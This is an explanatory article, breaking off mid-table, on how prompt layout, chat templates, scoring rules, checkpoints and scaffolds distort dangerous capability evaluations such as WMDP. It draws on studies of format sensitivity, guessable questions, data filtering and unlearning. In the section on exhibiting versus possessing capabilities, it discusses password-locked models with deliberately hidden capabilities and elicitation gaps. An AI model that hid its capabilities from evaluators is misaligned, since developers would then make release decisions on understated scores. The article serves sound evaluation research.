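# Prompt format and chat templates as confounds in dangerous capability evaluations

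## What does a dangerous capability evaluation measure, and where does the prompt format come in?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would enable serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, mostly before a model's release. Some are multiple-choice exams on virology, and others are long exercises in which a model tries to break into a practice network. Separate tests measure whether the model is willing to help. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities. A refusal to explain how to grow a pathogen is a good result in a propensity test but almost uninformative in a capability test.

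Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Google DeepMind attaches "alert thresholds" to its tests to flag, before the next full risk assessment, when a model is close to a critical level of capability. These thresholds are only as reliable as the elicitation behind the scores, meaning the effort to get a model to perform at its best. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of company policies, gave Google DeepMind 50% on whether it had justified that its elicitation would match that of real attackers.

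A score can be too high or too low, and one that is too low usually does more harm. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn that a developer who underestimates a model's capabilities could make a catastrophic decision about deployment. The error is also hard to notice, because a reassuring score gives nobody a reason to test again. If the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back.

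Scores that are too high also do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. For a single model, a needless safeguard burdens legitimate users. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Their attempt to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. They add that removing such knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

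### From a row in a file to a prompt

Researchers cannot measure a model's capability directly, so they infer it from indicators such as test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of theoretical quantity a "construct", a term from social science. A confound is a feature of the test that changes the score without changing the capability. Output format is a common confound. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 21.1% of benchmarks require a specific format that can itself be hard for a model to produce.

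A harmless question about how glucose enters a muscle cell shows where such features come in. It is reworded from a sample in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and the software for running them. The sample comes from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. The question starts as a row in a file, with four candidate answers and a note of the correct one. Testing software turns the row into a prompt, sends the prompt to the model, cleans up the response, compares it with the correct answer and averages the results over all the questions. *Concepts & Architecture*, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, describes this sequence for the lab's open-source testing tool, the LM Evaluation Harness.

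A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. So, separately from the biology, the test designer has to decide what text to give the model and which output to score.

For a base model, which has had pretraining only, the usual layout is plain text:

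```
Question: How does glucose get into a muscle cell?
A. Through a transporter protein called GLUT4
B. Only if insulin is present
C. Through hexokinase
D. Through monocarboxylic acid transporters
Answer:
```

A base model continues text and has no training as an assistant. The bare "Answer:" makes a letter a likely continuation, but the model may start a sentence instead. Prompt wording also varies between testing tools. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four tools and finds that each uses a different prompt for the same science exam.

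A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples, usually five for MMLU, before the real question. Each example has the same layout and ends with its correct letter. The examples show the model what its answer to the glucose question should look like, without giving any information about glucose. Hugging Face explains that a model with examples in its prompt is less likely to answer with something other than the four letters.

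Chat models also need a chat template, the set of fixed markers and role labels that software wraps around a conversation before the model reads it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Zephyr-7B, an open model. In its template, one marker opens the user's turn, the glucose question follows, a second marker closes the turn, and a third opens the assistant's turn, where the model begins its reply. The result is still one string of tokens, which the model continues much as a base model would, but training has tied the model's behaviour to those particular markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct comes from the same base model as Zephyr but uses different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the examiner leaves off the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

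EleutherAI's *Chat Templates* explains that, when a template is on, the harness automatically turns each solved example into a pair of messages, with the question in the user's turn and the answer letter in the assistant's. The model then receives a conversation in which the assistant has already answered several exam questions with just a letter, although the model wrote none of those answers. An examiner can switch off this conversion, or add a system message, which gives general directions at the start of the conversation. When the template is on, the harness also drops the space it normally puts between "Answer:" and the letter.

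### Four ways to mark the answer

Even if the model has learned that GLUT4 carries the glucose, its mark still depends on the scoring rule, the procedure that classifies its output as right or wrong.

Under letter-likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The software looks up the probability of each option letter as the next token and takes the largest:

chosen answer = the letter, among A, B, C and D, with the highest P(letter | prompt)

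Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives 40% to the word "Glucose", which would begin a full sentence, 6% to A and 2% to each of the other letters. The model scores the point because A is the most probable letter, although it would probably not have written a letter if it had generated its own answer. This rule avoids unreadable answers, which is a large part of its appeal, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. Hugging Face points out that companies do not always expose these for closed models, and EleutherAI supports the method only through interfaces that accept raw text, not those that accept a list of chat messages.

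In extraction from written text, the prompt requests a fixed form, commonly a last line such as "ANSWER: A", and the software searches the model's reply for it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, publishes a tool called Inspect with several rules of this kind. According to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*, a reply that lacks the required pattern counts as incorrect and adds zero to the average. A model that wrote two accurate sentences about GLUT4 but omitted the last line would score zero, as would a model that refused. Inspect would record an invalid format as the reason in both cases, so an examiner has to read the replies to tell them apart.

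Cloze scoring does away with the letters. The model sees the question without the list of options, and the software works out how probable each candidate answer would be as a continuation, one candidate at a time. It adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens:

score = log P(first token | question) + log P(second token | question, first token) + …

Each term in this sum is zero or negative, so extra tokens tend to lower the total, which favors "Through hexokinase" over the longer correct answer. EleutherAI's *Multiple choice normalization* describes this bias towards short answers and a correction that divides the sum by the answer's length. The harness reports accuracy with and without this correction by default, as EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* shows. Cloze scoring also works poorly for questions like "Which of the following is true?", because the prompt doesn't list the options.

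Open questions have no answer letters or fixed set of candidate answers, so a second model often acts as judge. The judge receives the question, the reply and a description of what a correct answer should contain, and writes a grade, which the software extracts. A competent judge would give the two sentences about GLUT4 full credit. But the score also depends on the judge's mistakes. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, judges often run with some randomness by default, so a borderline answer can pass in one run and fail in the next. If the examiner names no judge, Inspect by default uses the model under test to grade its own answers.

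### Which version of the model, and what surrounds it

A product name can cover several checkpoints, which are saved versions from different stages of training. The base model is the result of pretraining on a large body of text and other data. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which produces the safety-trained model that they release. They may also train a helpful-only model to follow instructions but not to refuse.

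Checkpoint and format tend to change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. An evaluator naturally gives the base model plain text and the released model a chat template. If the released model then scores lower on questions about pathogens, the drop could come from refusals, the template or a real loss of knowledge, and it is impossible to tell which from the two average scores alone.

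An examiner may also build a scaffold around any checkpoint, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or helper models. A hacking exercise needs a scaffold, though the glucose question does not, and the result can depend heavily on which scaffold is used. Epoch AI finds that the scaffold has a very large effect on tests of AI agents, whereas the prompt now typically has a small effect on simple exams of reasoning models (those that work through intermediate steps before answering).

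The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), published by Li and colleagues, is a standard public test of hazardous knowledge with 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, gives the split as 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The test is a proxy because a public list of the dangerous facts themselves would help attackers. Academics and technical consultants instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

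Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The inference from a low score holds only if the model tried to answer and the test registered what it knew, which depends partly on the scoring rule. The questions also have faults of their own. Li and colleagues gave no solved examples and used letter-likelihood scoring. The version for the UK institute's tool, Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, instructs the model to reply with only "ANSWER:" and a letter. People will call the result of either procedure a WMDP score.

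### Exhibiting a capability and possessing it

Greenblatt and colleagues define two terms for the gap between what a test records and what a model can do. A model exhibits a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. In their example, translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

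By that standard, five solved questions on other topics look reasonable, since they show the form of an answer but give no facts about glucose. A long prompt that teaches a method would be harder to classify. Greenblatt and colleagues call their account informal and say they know of no rigorous one.

Under this definition, it is much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. If the model does well with one reasonable prompt, scoring clearly above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option exam, that is good evidence that it has the capability. To show that it lacks the capability, an examiner would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and a hard-to-find one might always produce a higher score. When such a prompt exists and the developer does not know it, Greenblatt and colleagues say that the capability is hidden from the developer. (The password-locked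 models in their title are models in which they hid capabilities on purpose.) The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score better elicitation would produce. Since nobody knows the second score, any figure for the gap is an estimate.

Prompting also captures only part of what an attacker can do. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) could easily bring out, and anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it. A developer whose safety-trained model gets a low score therefore still has to find out how much capability the score misses, and which combination of checkpoint, format, scoring rule and scaffold would give a score that a determined attacker is unlikely to beat.

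## How far can the layout of a question and the scoring rule move a score?

Changing the layout of a question, without changing the question itself, can move a model's score by less than one percentage point or by more than 80. The very large changes mostly happen because software fails to recognise or record the model's answer. Without such failures, the effect is usually a few points for recent leading models, but it can be much larger for small open models. Nearly all of this evidence comes from general-knowledge and safety tests, with a smaller amount from cybersecurity tests.

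### FormatSpread and the early evidence

The best-known early result comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, who built a tool called FormatSpread. It starts from the prompt format that a task's designers wrote and generates other formats with the same meaning. A format such as "Passage: … || Answer: …" has labels, separators after the labels, and spacing between the fields. FormatSpread can put the labels in capitals, swap the colon for another separator, move the fields onto separate lines or number the options differently. It doesn't reword the labels, and it keeps the same solved examples in the same order. The tool then estimates one quantity for each task:

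spread = accuracy in the best format − accuracy in the worst format

Running every format on every question would take too many model runs, so the tool chooses which formats to test. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy, Beta(α + answers right, β + answers wrong), where α and β encode a starting guess. In each round, it draws one random value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. Poor formats soon stop getting the highest draw, so most of the testing goes to formats that might be the best. The tool uses half of its test budget to find the best format this way and the other half to find the worst, testing the format with the lowest draw instead.

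Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats on 53 tasks for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model. The median spread between the best and worst formats was 6.4 accuracy points, and the largest was 56. LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, had a spread of 76 points on one task. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so using the same format for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, switching to a second format gave the other model a lead of at least two points about 14% of the time.

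A spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so it can grow but not shrink as more formats are tested. The median of 6.4 therefore describes an ordinary test much better than the maximum of 56. Sclar and colleagues also got most of their results from a method related to letter-likelihood scoring, which does not show what the model would have written in each format.

### How much of the effect is scoring error?

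Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined that question in *Flaw or Artifact?*, using seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On the multiple-choice exams, they compared letter-likelihood scoring with a second model that judged the written answer. On ARC-Challenge, a school science exam, letter-likelihood scoring gave Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, an accuracy anywhere from 25% (chance level) to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points with letter-likelihood scoring and 0.5 with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of the models more consistent. Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from about 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order and values near 0 mean that the orders are unrelated.

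The wording of the templates may explain this. One asks the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, and four label the options with numbers instead of letters. A model that follows the first instruction begins with "I", so the probabilities of the letters at that position may be a poor measure of which option it will choose. Gemma-2 averaged 90% with the judge, about the same as with its best template under letter-likelihood scoring, so its scores with the weaker templates had understated its knowledge.

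Hua and colleagues found the same pattern in older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02, which suggests that improvements in newer models don't fully explain the pattern. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity was an artifact of scoring. However, they did not rerun FormatSpread's formats and tasks, so it is unknown how much of the 2023 result would remain if a judge scored the answers.

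Their human check also shows that some sensitivity is real. Three annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's answers to many hard questions therefore changed with the wording, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average score. A stable average may be enough for comparing a model with a threshold, but it does not show that the model reliably knows any particular fact.

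Hua and colleagues changed two things at once, since letter-likelihood scoring uses probabilities and the judge reads text. A cleaner test scores the same replies again with a different rule, so any difference must come from the scoring. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, call this re-scoring and distinguish it from re-generation, in which the examiner changes the prompt and collects new replies.

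Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small open models on ARC-Challenge, using a scorer that took the first character of each reply as the answer. With four ordinary prompts, the models averaged between 71% and 90%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, their scores fell to between 10% and 20%, worse than guessing, because the replies began with words like "Let" or "First", which the scorer marked wrong whatever came later. A second program searched the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer" and recovered 93.8% of the loss on average. Across ten models, scores also differed by 5 to 57 points between the four ordinary prompts, but those figures came from the same first-character scorer, so they may include some scoring error.

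Strict output formats cause similar failures. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) tested four open models on the same questions from seven benchmarks, using five different sets of output instructions. The average gap between the best and worst instructions was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points for Phi-4, a much smaller model. One set asked for a JSON object, a common data format for software. Phi-4 usually put its JSON inside a code block, which the instructions forbade, and the scorer could read only 2.8% of its replies, giving it an accuracy of 0.7%. Mehta also limited every reply to 24 tokens, which left models little room to explain an answer before giving it. A developer can use this result to judge whether another program could read Phi-4's output, but can learn almost nothing from it about what the model knows.

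Evaluators also have to decide how to score replies that a program cannot read. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of knowledge about early literacy, sends replies that its pattern search cannot read to a model judge, and excludes any that remain unreadable instead of counting them as wrong. It also records whether the pattern search or the judge produced each verdict. Excluding unreadable replies avoids penalizing a model for its formatting, but it could inflate the score of a model whose unreadable replies are mostly on the hardest questions. Reporting the score both with these replies excluded and with them counted as wrong would show how much the choice affects the result.

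### Sensitivity in recent models

Sclar and colleagues studied models from 2023, and several of the later studies used small ones. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) included two leading commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and altered the questions in ways meant to preserve their meaning. For each type of change, it reports the drop in score from the unaltered prompt to the worst variant, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

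| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 7.1 to 9.4 points |
| Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 to 21.6 |
| Rewording by another model | 0.4 | 5.7 | about 0 to 1.2 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that leading models are about as sensitive as open ones. For a dangerous capability evaluation, though, the first row matters less, because proofreading the questions should remove the typos. The second row is closest to a choice of layout, and the two commercial models lost less than two points there. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, whereas an examiner trying to get its best performance would allow more. Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from typos and similar damage only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

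Individual answers moved more than the averages. Romanou and colleagues separated the variation in right and wrong answers caused by some questions being harder than others from the variation caused by the same question changing its result between prompts. Changes between prompts made up more than a quarter of the total variation for the commercial models and roughly half for most of the open ones. Each prompt was run only once, so these shares include any randomness in the models' replies and are upper limits on the effect of the prompt.

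There is some evidence that changes in wording affect newer models less. *CombEval* (2026) presents counting problems both in a fixed template and in natural language, and records how often a model solves both versions of the same problem. For GPT-5.5, this rate was only 0.76% below its accuracy on the original template. The drop was larger for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Gemini 3 Flash preview. Counting problems have a single checkable answer, so this result may not extend to open-ended questions about laboratory work.

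### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items

Removing the answer options changes a question more than moving a line break does. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured the effect of removing them in 4,400 evaluations, in which five models answered 220 items in multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Higher scores mean safer answers on the first three tests and more accurate answers on the last two.

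| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The averages don't show the large differences between models. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 32.9 points higher in the open-ended version than in the multiple-choice one, while GPT-5.2 scored 2.9 points higher. GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice version and Opus ranked first in the open-ended one.

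It would be natural to read the table as a measure of how the models behave with and without options. But a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones, so the scoring rule changed together with the format. If S(format, rule) is the score for a given format and scoring rule, the measured difference has two parts:

S(open, judge) − S(choice, extraction) = [S(open, judge) − S(choice, judge)] + [S(choice, judge) − S(choice, extraction)]

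The first bracket compares the two formats under one judge, and the second compares two ways of marking the same multiple-choice replies. Gringras measured only the total, so a lenient judge could produce a positive difference even if the models knew and believed the same things in both versions. To separate the two parts, the judge would also have to mark the stored multiple-choice replies. Even then, the first bracket would reflect the models alone only if the judge were equally accurate on both kinds of reply.

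Gringras says the differences describe the whole procedure, and reports some checks. Extraction failed on only 10 of the 2,200 multiple-choice replies, so unreadable answers explain very little of the differences. A model-run audit of 30 open-ended answers on the bias test found no lenient verdicts, but the sample was small and that test had one of the smaller differences. On MMLU, three of the 50 questions referred to options that the open-ended version did not show. Excluding them reduced the advantage of multiple choice from 8.8 points to 6.0 when the models answered directly. The two versions are also different tasks, since a model that can see the options can sometimes guess from them.

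The main study covers 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks, and compares direct questions with three scaffolds. In one scaffold the model could use simple tools, and in another a second copy of the model criticised the first draft. Each of these two scaffolds lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. On TruthfulQA alone, map-reduce lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 64.2%.

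In map-reduce, a first call to the model breaks the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer one sub-question each, and a last call combines their answers. For the glucose question, a worker might see only "What moves sugar across a cell membrane?" and write a sentence about it, which the last call would have to match to a letter. Gringras traced 150 such runs and found signs of answer options in 75 of the original inputs but in at most five of the inputs at any worker position. The scaffold had turned much of a multiple-choice test into an open-ended one, and an evaluator who looked only at the final answers would not have known about the change.

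To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions on five models. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe or correct answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss on four of the models, but none of it on Llama 4. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so seeing them may not account for all of the recovery. Still, a large part of the apparent loss of safety probably came from a change in the test.

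Scoring decisions could also reverse the direction of a result. With the tool-using scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro appeared to lose 1.6 points when Gringras counted unreadable replies as unsafe, and to gain 0.6 when Gringras left them out. One measure for DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 14.2 points under an earlier scorer that searched for refusal phrases, but rose by 3.6 under the model judge.

### From general tests to dangerous capabilities

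Gringras did not test knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the other studies used school science, general knowledge or mathematics. Applying their results to dangerous capabilities is therefore an inference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, similarly calls format sensitivity in safety tests in general "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect".

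The inference is stronger for scoring errors than for the models' own sensitivity to layout. A program that cannot read an answer inside a code block will fail in the same way whether the question concerns glucose or a pathogen. Such failures may be more common on harder exams. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on automatic marking, reports that a pattern-matching program failed to read 0.1% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model's answers on ARC-Challenge but 25.2% on GPQA. It is much less certain how far layout changes a model's apparent knowledge of virology, because none of these studies measured it.

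The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity. Berriche and colleagues examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions and tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions cover subjects such as software vulnerabilities and attackers' techniques, but they don't require the models to carry out attacks. None of the benchmarks treats following a format as part of the skill it measures. When Berriche and colleagues applied the same prompt and scoring rules to all the benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

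Scoring errors were typically small but could be very large. Using a different program to extract the answers changed the scores of eight of the ten models, by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. Switching between scoring by probability and scoring by written answer changed scores by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9. One model scored 48 points below comparable models because the prompt template did not suit it.

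The clearest case involved Qwen3.6, an open reasoning model. One benchmark's settings stopped text generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break during its opening reasoning, so it was cut off before it answered and the software recorded an empty reply. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish, gave it enough tokens to do so and removed the reasoning before marking, its score rose by 85.9 points. The original score was therefore at most about 14%, which by itself would look like strong evidence that the model knew very little about cybersecurity.

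## Do multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge measure that knowledge?

When software misreads an answer, the score usually comes out too low. Multiple-choice tests can also give scores that are too high, because the correct answer is in the prompt and a model may be able to pick it out without knowing the fact being tested. Many questions in the biology part of WMDP can be answered this way. A gap between two similar models' scores is still fairly good evidence that one knows more than the other, but neither score shows how much the model knows.

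### Guessing from the options

The most detailed check comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who trained language models from scratch with and without text about dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They used WMDP's 1,273 biology questions to measure the difference, so they first looked for ways to score well without the knowledge. Always picking the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. An earlier paper, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), puts the longest-option figure at 42%, perhaps because it measures length or treats ties differently. It also reports that options such as "All of the above" are correct most of the time, and that gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, tends to choose "All of the above" whatever its position in the list.

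O'Brien and colleagues then showed three open models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 scored highest even though its training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out, so it probably wasn't recalling answers it had seen during training.

All three models got the same 405 questions right. If they had guessed at random, they would all have been right on about 20. At their actual success rates, they would all have been right on about 179 if each model's correct guesses were independent of the others'. Some questions therefore contain clues that different models can use.

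A simple formula shows how much guessing could matter. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate *g*:

score = k + (1 − k) × g

The model that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered text scored 52.79%. That score corresponds to knowledge of about 37% of the answers if guesses on the rest succeed 25% of the time, and about 13% if they succeed as often as the longest-option rule. Real models' answers don't divide so neatly into knowledge and guesses, but the same score is clearly compatible with very different amounts of knowledge.

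WMDP's cybersecurity questions may have the same fault. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) looks at 21 questions on which an attack raised a model's accuracy again after unlearning. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of them, compared with 14% of the seven other questions. The sample is very small, but it suggests that some of the apparent recovery of knowledge could be better guessing.

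### Removing the guessable questions

O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the "robust" set. Their figures imply that the three models scored about 34%, 29% and 27% on this set when shown only the answer options, so most of the clues those models had used were gone.

A stronger model might still find clues that these three missed. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, found this in 11,990 four-option legal exam questions that Ukraine publishes for candidate judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options alone, in eight random orders, and removed every question that it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used to select the questions, scored 51.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%.

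A habit of choosing one letter can also raise an options-only score. Llama 3.1 8B answered A to 92% of the questions and scored 29.2%, because A was correct more often than any other letter. Ovcharov calculated the score each model's letter habits would produce on their own and subtracted it, which left 26.5 points for GPT-5.6, 0.5 for Llama, and close to zero for most of the other models.

WMDP covers different material, and its robust set excludes questions that three models could guess, not just one. But those were open models from 2024 and 2025, so a leading model in late 2026 may still be able to guess some of the 868 questions from clues in them. It is safer to give the model under test only the answer options, correct for its preference for certain letters, and report the result next to its ordinary score.

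Some of the guessable questions may also be worth keeping, since guessing well can itself take knowledge. One of the 405 asks what the enzyme RNA polymerase does when influenza replicates. The correct option is the longest, but it is also the only one that describes what such a virus does, and someone who knew some virology could work out the question from it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compares 12 models with and without the questions and finds that their written reasoning only sometimes relies on shallow tricks. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding flawed questions, has models reconstruct the missing question from the options. It reports a shortcut only if they choose the right answer but reconstruct a different question. By that standard, some of the 405 questions would probably stay in the test.

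### What a data filter's effect looks like

The choice of questions changes how well a safeguard appears to work. O'Brien and colleagues listed 6,178 technical terms and, for most of training, left out any document that contained at least two of them. In their "weak filter" model, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The table compares this model with the unfiltered one and shows the number of correct answers in brackets.

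| | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable | 868 robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.79% (672) | 73.33% (297) | 43.20% (375) |
| Weak-filter model | 41.16% (524) | 56.79% (230) | 33.87% (294) |
| Drop in points | 11.63 | 16.54 | 9.33 |
| Share of the score above 25% that was lost | 42% | 34% | 51% |

The overall score is the average of the two subset scores, weighted by the number of questions. For the unfiltered model:

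(405 × 73.33% + 868 × 43.20%) ÷ 1,273 = 52.79%

The filtered model answered 148 fewer questions correctly than the unfiltered one. The guessable questions make up 32% of the test but account for 67 of those 148, or 45% of the drop. If they tested only the ability to spot long answers, removing biology text should hardly have changed the score on them. The unfiltered model was probably using some knowledge of biology on them too, either to answer the question or to see which option was plausible.

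The filter lowers scores on the robust questions by the fewest percentage points, but it removes about half of the score above chance there, a larger share than on the other questions. This share is closer to what a developer wants to know, but calculating it assumes that a model with no knowledge would score 25%. Such a model would score higher on the guessable questions, so the 34% in the table probably understates how much relevant knowledge the filter removed.

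### Removing the options

O'Brien and colleagues also made a cloze version of the test, with a correction for answer length. They used OpenAI's o3 model to identify 197 questions that don't work without the list of answers, such as those with "Both A and C" as an option. On the other 1,076, where chance is still 25%, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, the weak-filter model 26.8%, and a model with a stricter filter 24.4%.

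This version of the test changed which safeguard looked better. The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text and tries to leave other text unaffected. Scores were slightly lower with circuit breaking than with filtering on the robust multiple-choice questions, but slightly higher on the cloze questions. A developer who used only one of these tests would therefore have chosen a safeguard partly based on question format.

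One possible reason is that a filtered model can still use general exam technique when it sees the options. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by altering their internal activity, the multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but the cloze scores did not. They suspect that the attack raised scores through general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. But the two tests also contain different questions. The cloze version has 1,076 questions, so it must include at least 208 of the 405 guessable ones. Scoring every model on the questions the tests share would show how much of the reversal comes from the format.

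A low score after circuit breaking does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. The filtered models then did well, but the circuit-broken models still did badly, which is useful for preventing misuse.

Cloze scores can also understate knowledge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes models that learned the same facts from differently worded text. Their scores differed when based on the probability of each answer's exact wording, but were similar when based on the most favourable of several wordings. Filtered models were trained on much less text written in the style of the answers, so some of their drop on the cloze questions could come from unfamiliar wording.

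Comparisons with other open models also suggest that the cloze version misses some knowledge, which would make a chance-level cloze score weaker evidence of ignorance than it appears. Google's Gemma-3 4B scored higher than the unfiltered model on the robust multiple-choice questions (52.4% to 43.2%), but the two scored almost the same on the cloze questions (36.2% and 36.3%). Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 72.4% on the full multiple-choice test to 46.3% on the cloze version.

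### Was the filtered model just less used to exams?

Filtering could lower a multiple-choice score without removing any hazardous knowledge if the deleted documents had taught the model how such exams work. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after removing those that their list of terms flagged. If the filtered model had only lacked practice with multiple-choice questions, it should then have caught up with the unfiltered model.

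On the robust questions, the unfiltered model improved from 43.55% to 45.62% and the weak-filter model from 33.87% to 35.83%, so the gap between them barely changed, from 9.7 points to 9.8. Both models had already seen a large amount of exam-style text in the last stage of their original training, which probably explains why training on more of it helped so little.

Inexperience with multiple choice is therefore unlikely to explain the filter's effect. But the extra practice would not have taught the filtered model the usual wording of virology papers, so the doubt about the cloze scores remains. The check also can't show how many of either model's correct answers were guesses.

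### Open-ended answers

Asking for free-text answers may matter more with recent models. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) finds that large models tend to score higher when they can reason about a list of options than when they answer in free text.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared 12 unlearning methods, each applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using written answers to WMDP's biology questions. The score was the share of replies that a second model judged to imply the correct answer. The table shows two of the methods, NPO and RMU.

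| | Multiple-choice accuracy | Written answers | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28% | 2% | 46% |
| RMU | 27% | 16% | 60% |

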